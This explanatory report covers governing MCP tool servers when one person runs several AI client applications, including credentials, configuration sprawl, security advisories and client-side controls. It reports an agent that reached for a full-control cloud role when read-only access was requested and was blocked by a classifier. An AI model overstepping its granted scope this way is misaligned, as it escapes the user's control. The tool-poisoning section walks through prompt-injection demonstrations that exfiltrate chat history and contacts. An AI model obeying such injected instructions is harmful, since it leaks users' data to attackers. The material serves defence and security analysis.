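# Governing the tools that AI agents use when one person runs many client applications

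## What a tool-integration protocol does

A tool-integration protocol is a shared set of message formats that AI applications use to find and use outside software, for example to search a mailbox, query a database or open a bug report. A language model by itself only produces text, so another program has to carry out any actions. When the model and that program work together over many steps, often with little supervision, people call the combination an AI agent. The most widely used tool-integration protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024.

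One person may run a chat app, a code editor and a background agent that all reach the same mailbox and code repository. Each application keeps its own settings, approvals and credentials, so a restriction set in one has no effect in the others. Control could belong to the application, the tool's operator, the user's employer or something in between. The case for each depends on how applications connect to tools.

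### Why a shared protocol

Without a common format, every application needs its own connector for every tool, so m applications and n tools need up to m × n connectors. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, gave the reason for the project as the need for a custom implementation for each new data source. Under a shared protocol, each application implements one side once and each tool implements the other side once, for a total of about m + n implementations. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Gupta, 2025) gives the example of ten applications and 100 tools, which could need 1,000 connectors without a shared protocol but need 110 with MCP.

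OpenAI's earlier plugins had a standard format for describing tools but tied developers to one company's models (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025, *Systematization of Knowledge*). MCP avoided this limit because Anthropic's competitors adopted it. OpenAI did so in March 2025, and Google DeepMind confirmed support a month later. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the standard to a foundation under the Linux Foundation.

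Usage has grown quickly since. Gupta's monthly tracker shows about 656 million downloads of the Python and TypeScript development kits in the 30 days to mid-November 2026, and 64,935 servers in the official registry on 15 November. Both figures are loose measures of use, because automated builds download the same package repeatedly and anyone can list a server that nobody uses. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a narrower count of over 950 servers in July, with millions of daily users, in the directory for Anthropic's own Claude applications.

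### The parts and how they connect

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has three roles, described in *Architecture* (2026), a page of its official specification. The **client application**, which MCP documents call the host, is the AI program that the person uses. It runs the conversation with the model, decides which connections to allow and handles the user's consent. It contains one or more **protocol clients**, each of which communicates with exactly one server. A **tool server** is a program that offers tools and data through the protocol. The MCP documentation gives Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, as an example. The editor creates one protocol client when it connects to a server for the error-tracking service Sentry, and another when the user adds a server for local files.

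The design keeps servers apart from one another. The client application keeps the full conversation and sends each tool server only what a particular request contains. This protects privacy, but a tool server that receives a request to delete a file, for example, does not receive the conversation that led to it.

A tool server can run in either of two places. A local server is a process on the user's computer. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2024) describes the first working version, in which the Claude desktop app started these processes itself and exchanged messages with them over standard input and output, the plain text channels that an operating system gives every program. A local server normally runs under the user's account, so unless something confines it, it can open any file the user can open. If three client applications list the same local server in their settings,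 each usually starts its own copy.

A remote server runs on another machine and receives requests over HTTP, the protocol of the web. It can serve thousands of people and many client applications at once, so it needs a way to determine whose data each request may access. At the launch, Anthropic promised tools for remote servers, but it shipped tools for local servers first.

### One tool call from start to finish

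Suppose a user has connected a code editor to a remote tool server for tracking bugs. The protocol client first sends a request named `tools/list`. The server replies with a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. The server's developer writes the descriptions, and the model reads them.

The client application then places those descriptions in the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. Applications differ in how they do this. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports on five coding agents connected to GitHub's official server, which has 44 tools. Four of the agents sent all 44 descriptions to the model with every request. The fifth, Hermes, sent descriptions of seven tools, two of which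 let the model look up and run the rest as needed.

The user now types that the login page crashes and asks for a bug report. The model's output names a tool, `create_issue`, and supplies arguments for it. So far nothing has happened outside the editor. The client application can run the call at once, show it to the user for approval or refuse it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on the subject, a human should always be able to deny a call, but the protocol does not prescribe any particular way of asking. If the call goes ahead, the protocol client sends a request like this one, here without a block of metadata that every request must also carry:

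```
POST /mcp
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGci...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_issue

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_issue",
    "arguments": {
      "repository": "shop-website",
      "title": "Login page crashes on submit"
    }
  }
}
```

The tool server checks the request, creates the report and replies:

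```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Opened issue 412 in shop-website" }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The client application adds the text of the result to the model's context. The model then either writes an answer for the user or selects another tool, and the cycle repeats.

### Whose authority the call uses

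In the example, the model supplied a tool name and two arguments. The protocol client added the line that begins with "Authorization", which carries the user's credential, and the model never needed to see it. Every tool call relies on the authority of someone other than the model, either the user or whoever installed a credential on the server.

The experiment by Alier Forment and colleagues shows this separation. In the runs that used MCP, the GitHub server had its own credential, while the agent's shell, the window for typed commands, had none. The researchers had written the credential in the wrong form in one configuration file, so the server started with the name of a variable instead of the secret. The model could still list the tools, choose among them and send well-formed requests, but GitHub refused every call.

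A careless installation can undo the separation that the design provides. People often keep the credentials for local servers in a settings file or an environment variable, where an agent that can also read files or run commands on the same machine may be able to read them.

For remote servers MCP relies on OAuth, the standard behind the familiar web page that asks whether an application may access an account. OAuth involves these parties:

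- The user has rights over some data or service.
- The client is the software that seeks access, in this case the client application.
- The authorization server signs the user in, asks for consent and issues credentials.
- The tool server accepts those credentials and does the work.

The client application first opens the authorization server's page in a browser. The page names the application and lists the permissions it requests. Each permission is called a **scope**. One scope might cover reading bug reports and another creating them. If the user consents, the authorization server sends the browser back to the application with a short-lived code, which the application exchanges for an **access token**. The token is a string of characters that lets its holder use the service within the approved scopes, usually for a limited time. The application attaches the token to every request and never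 receives the user's password. For this process, the authorization server needs the application's name and return address, which it learns through client registration.

A token for the tool server grants access only to that server. If the server calls another company's service, it needs another credential, and that company may see only the tool server's name on the request.

MCP reduced the number of connectors that developers must write, but the number of permissions that someone must manage is still m × n for m client applications and n servers. This is because OAuth records a grant for one client application to use one service on the user's behalf. A person with four client applications and ten remote servers depends on 14 implementations of MCP, but may have given 40 separate grants, each with its own scopes and expiry date.

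### The revision of July 2026

Until mid-2026, a remote connection had to begin with a handshake. The protocol client sent an `initialize` message stating its protocol version, its name and the features it supported. The server could reply with a session identifier, which was optional, as Vaswani (2026) notes in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*. If the server sent one, the client had to repeat it on every later request.

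Sessions made large services harder to run. A busy service runs many identical copies of its server behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them. If one copy holds a client's session, the operator must either route that client to the same copy every time or give all the copies a shared session store.

The version that the maintainers published on 28 July 2026 removed the handshake and the protocol's session. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities in its metadata instead. Any copy of the server can therefore handle any request. The metadata should also include the client application's name, but the application supplies this name itself, so it does not prove identity.

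Many tasks still need memory between calls, and the revision makes that memory visible. In the example from the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a tool creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument when it adds an item. Logs can then show which basket each call touched. Developers of tool servers also have more to get right. Jones (2026), in *MCP Is Growing Up*, warns that if an identifier works for anyone who holds it, the risk has only moved from one layer to another. The specification's advice is to treat the identifier as a name and to check the caller's permission every time the identifier appears.

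The method and the tool's name now appear in the HTTP headers, as in the request above, so a service between the client application and the tool server can allow or block a call without reading its body. The list of tools may no longer depend on a connection's history, but it may depend on the credential in the request. A server can therefore show the tool for deleting records only to callers whose token has the scope for it.

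According to Copes's *Stateless MCP*, older clients and servers can stay on earlier versions of the protocol until both sides support the new one, so an organisation may well have traffic using both old and new versions for some time.

### Command-line tools as the alternative

An agent can act on outside services without MCP by running command-line programs, the text-driven tools that software developers already use. Models have seen many examples of these programs in training. Instead of calling an MCP tool such as `create_issue`, an agent with a shell can file the same bug report with a one-line command to GitHub's own program, `gh`.

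This is often enough for a single user. Alier Forment and colleagues gave seven coding agents the same job in a private GitHub repository: find an issue, create a branch, apply and commit a change, open a request to merge it, and count some files. Two of the agents don't support MCP, and they completed all eight of their runs in the main test. For agents that could use either MCP or the command line, MCP cost between 0.43 and 29 times as much across thirteen matched pairs, with a median of 0.93, so the study doesn't establish which is cheaper. Three of nineteen runs failed with each method.

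The stronger claim for MCP concerns organisations with many users. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (Malik, Talasu and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Microsoft staff, compares MCP with the command line on 14 dimensions and rates MCP better on nine, the command line better on three and neither better on two. Its main example is a company with 50 developers. It argues that with MCP the company runs one server, connects it to its sign-in system, sets permissions by person and by tool, and gets structured logs, whereas with the command line it needs a separate container, or isolated environment, for each developer and has to piece together an audit from the history of typed commands.

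Much of that result follows from the assumptions. The paper defines command-line access as an unrestricted shell and MCP access as a properly configured server, and it bases most of its ratings on reasoning from those definitions rather than on measurement. A careful company would not give agents unrestricted shells. It could give each agent a confined environment and a short-lived credential with narrow permissions, which the command-line programs of the large cloud providers already support. The cloud service enforces those permissions whichever interface the agent uses. Several of the merits that the paper credits to MCP also still require someone to implement them. The specification requires developers of tool servers to build access controls and rate limits, but it only recommends that client applications ask for confirmation of sensitive operations.

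A narrower version of the claim holds up. Rules and logs are easier to attach to a tool server than to free-form commands, because the server offers a fixed list of named operations, keeps the credential in a separate process and receives requests in one uniform format. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) reports a meeting of MCP's maintainers at which Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services said the protocol's value for companies lies in this "control point", while Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft said that no single protocol would solve every security problem. Both work for companies that sell MCP products, but independent practice is consistent with the narrower claim. Haldar's *Skills, CLIs, and MCP* describes a common arrangement in which one team runs the official MCP servers for a whole company and other teams build their agents on top of them.

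The control point works only if calls pass through it. Alier Forment and colleagues found that agents often ignored the interface they had been told to use. They had to remove credentials from the shell so that agents in MCP runs could not finish the job with `gh` instead. Most coding agents come with a shell. A company gains little from putting its permissions and logs in a tool server if its agents can also reach the service through a shell with a working credential.

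## How many client applications share tool servers, and what goes wrong

The best evidence on how many client applications a person runs comes from surveys of software developers. This evidence is indirect because the surveys cover AI tools in general, not connections to tool servers.

### How many AI tools people use

Most tech professionals use two to four AI tools, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026), a survey of 906 of the newsletter's readers. Of the respondents, 55% regularly used AI agents. One common arrangement was to run the coding agent Claude Code in a terminal and review its changes in a code editor alongside. If the editor has its own AI features, the engineer has two client applications working on the same code.

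The respondents to The Pragmatic Engineer's survey were readers who chose to take part. The questionnaire took 10 to 15 minutes, had mostly optional questions and came with the offer of a detailed report in return, which probably attracted people with a strong interest in AI tools. Engineers made up 55% of respondents and engineering leaders another 34%. The median respondent had 11 to 15 years of experience, and most respondents were in Europe or the United States. The result probably overstates how many AI tools an average developer uses. It may also include chatbots that users have never connected to a tool server.

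Two larger surveys come from JetBrains, which makes code editors and sells its own AI coding tools. *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) surveyed more than 10,000 developers in January, most of them recruited through Instagram advertisements that did not mention AI. *AI Coding Agents* surveyed more than 15,000 between May and July 2026. JetBrains weighted both samples to resemble developers worldwide. The table gives the share who used each tool at work.

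| Tool | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |
| JetBrains AI Assistant or Junie | 11% | 9% |
| OpenCode | no figure | 7% |
| Google Antigravity | 6% | 6% |
| ChatGPT (chatbot) | 28% | no figure |
| Gemini (chatbot) | 8% | no figure |
| Claude (chatbot) | 7% | no figure |
| Sum | 128% | 110% |

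A developer who uses two tools is counted in two rows, so dividing each column's sum by 100 gives the average number of listed tools per developer, which was 1.28 in January and 1.10 in the later survey. The second sum is smaller only because it leaves out chatbots. For the six coding tools with a figure in both columns, the sum rose from 85% to 103%.

In January, 90% of developers regularly used at least one AI tool at work. Since at most 90 developers account for the 128 uses per 100 developers, at least 38 of those uses were somebody's second or later tool. In the later survey, 39% of developers used Claude Code but only 31% used it most, so about 8% used it alongside something they used more. These averages don't show whether many developers use two tools or a few use five.

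Use of agents is also growing. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59% of respondents used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. The survey separates people who use one agent from people who use several, but several agents can run inside one client application, so this doesn't show how many people use more than one application.

Direct counts of client applications per person, or per tool server, are hard to find. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) instead counts server connections per client program, and 276 of the 341 programs it examined kept only one. The operator of a large tool server could count the applications each user connects. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, lets administrators control which client applications may connect to its server, but it publishes no figure for applications per user. It says that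 the server has over a million monthly users and handles more than five million tool calls every working day. Of those users, 44% work outside software teams, so surveys of developers miss a large group.

Much of the traffic is invisible to outsiders. *Building MCP servers in the real world* (Orosz and Nilsson, 2025) draws on accounts from 46 engineers and an interview with Jeremiah Lowin, who created a widely used kit for building tool servers. Lowin estimated that perhaps ten public servers get heavy use and said that most activity is on servers inside companies.

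### Forty-eight connections

Suppose an employee installs a chat app, a code editor, a terminal agent and a background agent on both a laptop and a desktop computer. If each of these eight installations uses the same six tool servers, the employee has 8 × 6 = 48 connections. The real number may be lower, because some applications copy their settings from one computer to another and few people connect every application to every server.

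If the employee wants to stop using one of the six servers, they may have to remove it from eight lists, because each installation has its own. Missing one leaves the server in use. The employee also has to find each list, and applications store them in different places. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 client applications on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that 85.2% keep their list of servers in a file. The most common file name, `mcp.json`, appeared in only 30.7% of those. Nearly a quarter of the applications use a database or browser storage, either instead of a file or alongside one. A program that checks a computer for unwanted servers therefore has to look in several places.

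For an employer with 500 such employees, one popular tool server may be connected to 4,000 installations (500 × 8), and the whole company has up to 24,000 connections. If each manual change takes two minutes, removing one server everywhere requires about 133 hours of staff time. When an employee leaves, the company must cut off eight installations, some of them perhaps on a computer it does not own.

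### Settings that differ between applications

An employee decides that no agent should delete bug reports, and switches off the `delete_issue` tool in the code editor. The editor stops offering that tool to the model. A week later, the employee asks the chat app to tidy up old reports. The tool is still on in the chat app's own list, so the app's model selects `delete_issue` and the app sends the call with a valid access token. The tool server deletes the reports because the token permits deletion and the server has no record of the choice made in the editor.

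This failure requires at least two client applications, because the setting would have worked with one. It doesn't require an attacker or a bug, since every program in the example did what its settings allowed.

Applications differ in which settings they have. Majeed and colleagues found that 77.2% let the user switch servers or tools on and off, while 37.2% had a step that holds a tool call until the user approves it. One in five had neither. The researchers used a language model to classify the code and checked samples by hand, with 96.5% agreement in the last check. Their sample weights little-known and popular projects equally, so the percentages describe what developers build rather than what most people use.

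Popular applications also differ in how they let users see and switch off tools. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, compared the code editors Cursor and Windsurf, the coding assistant Cline and the Claude desktop app. Some list every tool with its description and its own switch, while others show only the server's name, its status and a single switch. An instruction such as "turn off the delete tool everywhere" may therefore be impossible to carry out in some of the applications a person uses.

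The differences also limit what the operator of a shared tool server can do. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server pause during a tool call and ask the user for confirmation. Orosz and Nilsson report that, according to Lowin, most client applications did not support elicitation at the end of 2025, and using it with one that did not could break the whole conversation. Lowin's example was a payment company that would like to confirm transfers this way but leaves the feature out because it has to serve every application its customers use. A company that controls both the application and the server doesn't have this problem.

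### Forgotten grants

Suppose a developer connects a new coding agent to six tool servers in March, consenting to each connection, and deletes the agent in May. The six authorization servers receive no notice of the deletion and keep the grants on record. Many authorization servers also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that an application exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. If a copy of that token survives in a backup or on the servers of the company that made the agent, whoever obtains it may be able to keep using the developer's accounts.

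MCP has largely left the lifetime of these credentials to implementers. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance the US National Security Agency published in May, points out that the specification relies on OAuth tokens without setting rules for renewing or revoking them. Some drafts recommend that tokens expire, but the November 2025 version of the core specification, which the agency read, does not require it. The guidance describes this as a gap and gives no case of someone misusing a forgotten grant.

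This failure can happen with just one client application, and each additional one adds to it. The shares in the table above suggest how quickly leftover permissions could build up. In about half a year, GitHub Copilot's share of developers fell from 29% to 21%, and Cursor's fell from 18% to 12%. Some of the developers who left had probably connected those applications to tool servers and may never have withdrawn the permissions.

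### Shared credentials that hide who acted

Signing in 48 times is tedious, and many services let the user create a long-lived key once and paste it into each program that needs it. If an employee pastes the same key into all eight installations, the service receives every request under one credential. When a customer record changes at three in the morning, the log shows the employee's name and the key, but not whether the background agent on the desktop or the chat app on the laptop made the change, or whether the employee was involved.

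The same thing happens on a larger scale when a team installs one tool server with one credential for everybody. The service behind it receives every request under the server's account, so an action can be traced to a person only if the tool server keeps its own log of callers. The NSA notes that many servers keep minimal logs or none, that many require no credentials from callers, and that the protocol lets implementers decide whether to tie a session to an identity.

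Shared credentials hide who acted only when more than one client application or person uses them. Sharing a key also makes it harder to clean up after a theft. If someone steals the key from one installation, replacing it stops all eight at once, which gives the employee a reason to delay.

### One client's data reaching another

A shared tool server has to return each answer to the client application that asked for it. Many developers build their servers with the official MCP software kit for TypeScript, which until February 2026 could let a server send an answer to the wrong client. GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) explains how this happened.

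Every MCP request carries a number, and the answer repeats it. The kit's own clients count upwards from zero, so two client applications will often use the same number at the same time. That does no harm if the server keeps their connections apart. Some developers, however, created a single connection handler and used it for everybody. The handler kept a table of which request number belonged to which connection, and a second request with the same number overwrote the first:

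```
Ana's editor sends request 7     table: 7 -> Ana's connection
Ben's editor sends request 7     table: 7 -> Ben's connection
Ana's result is ready            server looks up 7, sends it to Ben
```

Ben's application is waiting for an answer numbered 7, so it can accept Ana's data as its own. A related flaw affected servers that used one server object for several connections. Progress messages and questions the server sent during a task could go to whichever client application had connected most recently.

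The flaw needs at least two client applications sending requests at the same time, and the advisory lists a single code editor on a developer's own machine as unaffected. Data can leak to another person if the applications belong to different people, but if both belong to Ana, her data only ends up in the wrong one of her own conversations. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the severity at 7.1 out of 10 and lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected. Version 1.26.0 stops with an error when a developer makes the mistake. The advisory names no victims, so it is unclear from the advisory whether any data has leaked.

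Asana, which makes project management software, released its MCP server on 1 May 2025. According to the security company UpGuard (2025), Asana discovered a bug on 4 June that could show one organisation's data to users in another, and it took the server offline. It notified customers on 16 June. The bug seems to have been present since the first release, so data may have been exposed for about five weeks. The data at risk was in projects, teams, tasks and similar records, within the limits of each user's permissions.

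TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that roughly 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers were affected. Data was exposed, but nobody has established that this caused harm. Asana said there was no attack, and UpGuard reports no indication that anyone viewed another organisation's data. But Asana also asked customers to check what they had recently received and delete anything that was not theirs, which suggests it could not rule out a leak.

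This can happen only when several organisations share a server, even if each user has just one client application. Asana chose not to restore the connections automatically, so customers had to reconnect by hand, which was more work for anyone with several client applications.

### Names that collide and servers that change

If two servers in the same client application both offer a tool called `search`, the application has to determine which one the model meant. Some applications add the server's name before the tool's name. In Li and Gao's example, the tool `add` on the server `server2` becomes `mcp_server2_add`. This works as long as the servers' names are different and not misleading. An attacker can publish a server under a name like `github-mcp` and hope that people mistake it for GitHub's own.

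The NSA warns that client applications often have no way to specify a unique identifier for a tool, so a tool from an outside server can replace a legitimate one. Such a collision can happen with only two servers in one application. Several applications add uncertainty because each may resolve the same collision differently. A user who checks which tool runs in the editor can't be sure that the same one runs in the chat app.

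A tool server may also change after the user approves it. The operator of a remote server can replace its code at any time. A local server may change whenever it starts if the settings file doesn't fix the package's version. Changes are frequent. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) collected 515 working servers with 9,273 past versions, about 18 per server. Most of these were probably ordinary maintenance, but maintenance can matter too. In an example from the NSA, developers deploy a simple weather server without restrictions and later adapt it to handle sensitive information about the people or property at a location. The agency says that an approved server can often gain new abilities or reach new data without further approval from the user.

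According to Li and Gao, client applications load new tool descriptions when they restart, when the user switches a server off and on, or when the settings file changes, but the four applications they tested do not all respond to the same events. An editor that has run since Monday and a chat app opened on Wednesday may therefore hold different descriptions of the same server's tools, and the person's approvals in the two applications may be for different things. In the same tests, applications also called a tool that no longer existed, because its name remained in the conversation and the model had selected it from there.

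A change after approval needs only one client application. More applications multiply the approvals that go out of date.

### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning means placing instructions to the model in a tool's description or output so that the model misuses its tools. It works because text from every connected server enters the same model context. A poisoned description can include instructions about other servers' tools, and the model may follow them.

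The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this across two servers in April 2025, in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The researchers connected a client application to a trusted tool server for the messaging service WhatsApp, and to a second server that they controlled themselves. The attack then went as follows:

1. The second server offered a harmless tool that returns a fact of the day. The user read the description and approved it.
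2. The next time the server started, it supplied a different description, which told the model how to handle WhatsApp messages. The application did not alert the user to the change.
3. The application placed the descriptions from both servers in the model's context, as it always does.
4. The user asked for a WhatsApp message to a friend. Following the altered description, the model put in another phone number and attached the user's chat history.
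5. The application asked the user to confirm. The visible part of the message looked like a short greeting, and the rest lay out of view to the right.
6. The user approved, and the trusted WhatsApp server sent the message.

The attacker's tool never ran. Running the second server in an isolated environment would not have helped, because that server only supplied a description. The trusted server also worked correctly, sending the message its client had requested.

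The NSA lists this demonstration under real-world security issues, but its source is the demonstration itself, in which the researchers attacked their own set-up. The agency introduces the list as risks that people have "identified and/or exploited", so it is unclear which cases involved real victims. It also says that the data left without the user's notice or approval, which is a little too strong, since Invariant Labs showed that a confirmation box did appear, though it was misleading.

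Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a variation on this method, in which a tool description tells the model to send the attacker the whole conversation once the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". An attacker could choose a rarer trigger, such as the appearance of a password-like key, to collect less but more valuable material.

The instructions can also arrive in a tool's output, even if the user has installed nothing malicious. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs sent an ordinary WhatsApp message to the user's number. When the agent listed recent chats, the message entered the model's context, and the agent leaked the user's contacts. The researchers found this attack harder than the first and had to adapt their text to where it would appear. They suggest that models may give tool output less weight than tool descriptions.

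An attacker's gains depend on what the agent's credentials allow. The NSA cites an attack on GitHub's tool server in which the user had granted access to all repositories, private and public, so an agent under an attacker's influence could copy the contents of a private repository into a public one. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* demonstrates a less obvious way to leak data, through a Slack tool server that Anthropic once maintained. Slack visits any posted link to show a preview. If an injected instruction makes the model post a link with private data in its address, Slack's visit sends the data to whoever runs the linked site.

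The fact that this attack works doesn't show how often attackers use it. Li and Gao scanned servers from four public registries and found 18 with suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions. That is few among tens of thousands of listings, but the scan would have missed a server that turns malicious only after approval.

Every attack described so far needs only one client application, and using several could even protect the user. A poisoned description enters an application's context only if that application is connected to the server supplying it. The attack in the first experiment would therefore have failed against someone who kept the WhatsApp server in one application and untried servers in another. The employee with 48 connections lacks this protection because all six servers are connected to every application.

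Shared servers also let poisoned text get around such a separation. Suppose the chat app reads a web page with hidden instructions and follows them by writing a bug report that contains further instructions. The code editor, which never saw the page, later reads the report from the same tool server and follows the new instructions, using its own access to the company's code. This route needs at least two client applications or agents. The NSA lists it as a risk wherever one agent's output becomes another's input, and much of the content on shared servers now comes from agents. Atlassian says that nearly a third of the tool calls on its server write data, and describes the fact that each addition gives the next agent more to work with as an advantage.

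### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The model in the WhatsApp demonstration was one because it had the user's permission to send messages and used it for the attacker. A tool server can also be a confused deputy, even if no model is deceived.

A tool server for WhatsApp had a flaw of this kind until version 0.2.1. Part of it is a bridge, a small program on the user's computer that stays signed in to the user's WhatsApp account and sends messages at the tool server's request. According to *CVE-2026-46555*, an entry published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the bridge accepted requests from any program running under the user's account, without requiring a credential. A program with no permission to use WhatsApp could therefore send messages through the bridge. It could also have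 the bridge attach any file the user could read, including private keys. Under some conditions, a web page open in the user's browser could do the same.

According to the entry, the programs that can call the bridge on a computer set up for MCP include other tool servers and code editor extensions, which the user may never have knowingly started. A message's recipient would see only the user's name, so the flaw also hid who had sent it. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), published in July, rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10. Both entries describe what an attacker could have done, but neither reports an attack.

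Any other program on the machine that was able to call the bridge could have misused it, even if the person ran only one client application. But each added application tends to bring its own extensions and start its own copies of local servers. With four applications and six local servers, up to 24 server processes may run on one computer under the same user account, and the bridge would have carried out requests from any of them.

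## The case for control by each client application

Every tool call passes through a client application before it reaches a tool server. The application has the user's request, the rest of the conversation, the name of the tool and its arguments, and it can ask the user before sending the call. No other party has all of this. The tool server receives only the call, and an operating system that prompts the user before a program opens a folder has no record of what the user asked the agent to do.

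Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company. A user asked the coding agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a cloud role with full control of the account. An automated check in the application compared the call with the request and blocked it. The cloud provider could not have made that comparison, because it would have received only the instruction about the role, not the user's request.

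The client application can also control actions that never reach a tool server. Alier Forment and colleagues found that an agent instructed to use MCP may switch to GitHub's `gh` program instead. The application that runs the agent's shell can block that command just as it can block a tool call.

MCP's designers intended the application to have this role, and Li and Gao describe it as the system's "central coordinator". Majeed and colleagues add an argument based on a comparison with software libraries. A program that uses a library contains the calls it will make, so reviewers can check them in advance. With MCP, the model chooses the calls while the program runs, so the place to intervene is the tool call itself.

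### What an application can control

The simplest control is a switch that turns off a server or a single tool. An approval prompt is more flexible because the application shows the user a proposed call and waits for an answer. In 5ire, one of the applications that Majeed and colleagues examined, the user can allow a tool once, always or never. Choosing "always" adds the tool to a list of tools that need no approval.

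Automatic running removes the prompts. Li and Gao describe a basic form that covers every tool on every connected server, and a detailed form that covers only the tools and servers the user selects. A newer form, which Anthropic calls auto mode, sends each proposed call to a classifier, which tries to block calls that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocked calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

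An employer can also impose settings that users cannot change, for example by placing a file in a protected directory on each computer.

### Which controls exist in practice

Majeed and colleagues' July 2026 study gives the broadest picture of these controls. They ran 46 searches on GitHub, 17 for phrases such as "MCP Client" in project descriptions and 29 for code typical of client applications. After removing duplicates, very small projects and those with fewer than ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, they had 6,994 candidates. The same code also appears in tool servers and software kits, so they had the language model GPT-5 read the most relevant files in each project and classify it. On 68 projects they had labelled by hand, the model identified 19 of the 21 client applications and mistook no other project for one.

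The researchers worked out categories of controls by hand from 50 of the 1,723 applications in the final set, then had a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, classify the rest. They found that 77.2% of the applications have on/off switches, 37.2% have an approval step, and 90.8% log some MCP activity.

The most common combination, in 40.0% of applications, was a log and an on/off list with no approval step. Another 32.3% had all three. NextChat, for example, logs the model's request and runs it immediately. ChatMCP shows a box that stays open until the user allows or cancels the call.

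The study counted an application as having a log even if it recorded only connections or errors, so it doesn't show that nine in ten keep a record of every tool call. The researchers read the code without running it, so they could not tell how many users leave an approval step switched on. Only 68.7% of the applications were assistants for end users. The rest were developers' tools and infrastructure, which may have less need for approval prompts, so the share with prompts could be higher among assistants.

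The study also leaves out proprietary applications, including some of the most popular. Li and Gao's comparison of Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and the Claude desktop app partly fills this gap, but it describes them only as they were in 2025. At that time, all four asked the user to confirm each tool call by default and offered some way to run tools automatically.

Anthropic has since changed its default. It released auto mode as a preview in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and opened it to all Claude Code users in July. In August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on those plans. Users can choose a different default.

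Cline has added settings that let employers keep chosen remote servers permanently on and block any that users add themselves, according to its documentation. In both products, fewer decisions now depend on a user's answer to a single prompt.

### Managed server lists in Claude Code

Anyone running Claude Code can connect it to any tool server unless an employer restricts this. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* describes eight levels of restriction, from no MCP servers to no limits. At one of the stricter levels, an administrator installs a file named `managed-mcp.json`, and Claude Code loads only the servers listed in it, with a few exceptions. A looser level gives every user a set of company servers and lets them keep their own.

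Between these is a list of approved servers from which users choose. An employer might write:

```
{
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://bugs.example.com/*" },
    { "serverCommand": ["node", "files.js"] }
  ],
  "deniedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://bugs.example.com/beta/*" }
  ]
}
```

When a user adds a server, Claude Code combines the lists from all applicable settings. It blocks the server if it matches the denied list, and otherwise checks it against the allowed list. Under these rules, the company's bug tracker loads unless its address begins with the `beta` path. Remote servers at other addresses do not load. A local server loads only if its start command is exactly `node files.js`.

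The first setting in the example is easy to leave out. Without it, Claude Code adds the user's allowed list to the employer's, so a user can approve more servers than the employer intended.

An employer can also make mistakes that weaken a rule without disabling it. Claude Code also accepts rules that match a server's name, but Anthropic warns that such a rule "is not a security control", because users choose the names and can call any server `github`. A rule that blocks `https://staging.example.com/*` covers only the standard port, so it doesn't block a server on port 8443 at the same address. A rule for a local server checks the start command but not the environment variables, some of which change the code that the command loads.

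Updates can change what a rule does. Before version 2.1.259, Claude Code checked the servers in `managed-mcp.json` against the allowed list. It now skips that check for most of them. If an employer had used the allowed list to keep some of those servers off, they would load after the update without notice.

The rules also differ between the places where Claude Code runs. The difference concerns connectors, Anthropic's name for tool servers that a user or administrator adds to a Claude account on the web. An organisation can set a connector's tool to "ask", which requires approval for every call, or to "blocked". Anthropic's documentation of how connectors reach Claude Code gives these rules:

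| Where the session runs | Employer's server lists | Tool set to "ask" | Tool set to "blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal or code editor | Apply to connectors | User must approve every call | Model never receives the tool |
| Cloud | Apply if they reach the session, but may need different address patterns | User must approve every call | Model never receives the tool |
| Desktop app, local session | Do not apply to connectors | Session's ordinary permission rules apply | Model never receives the tool |

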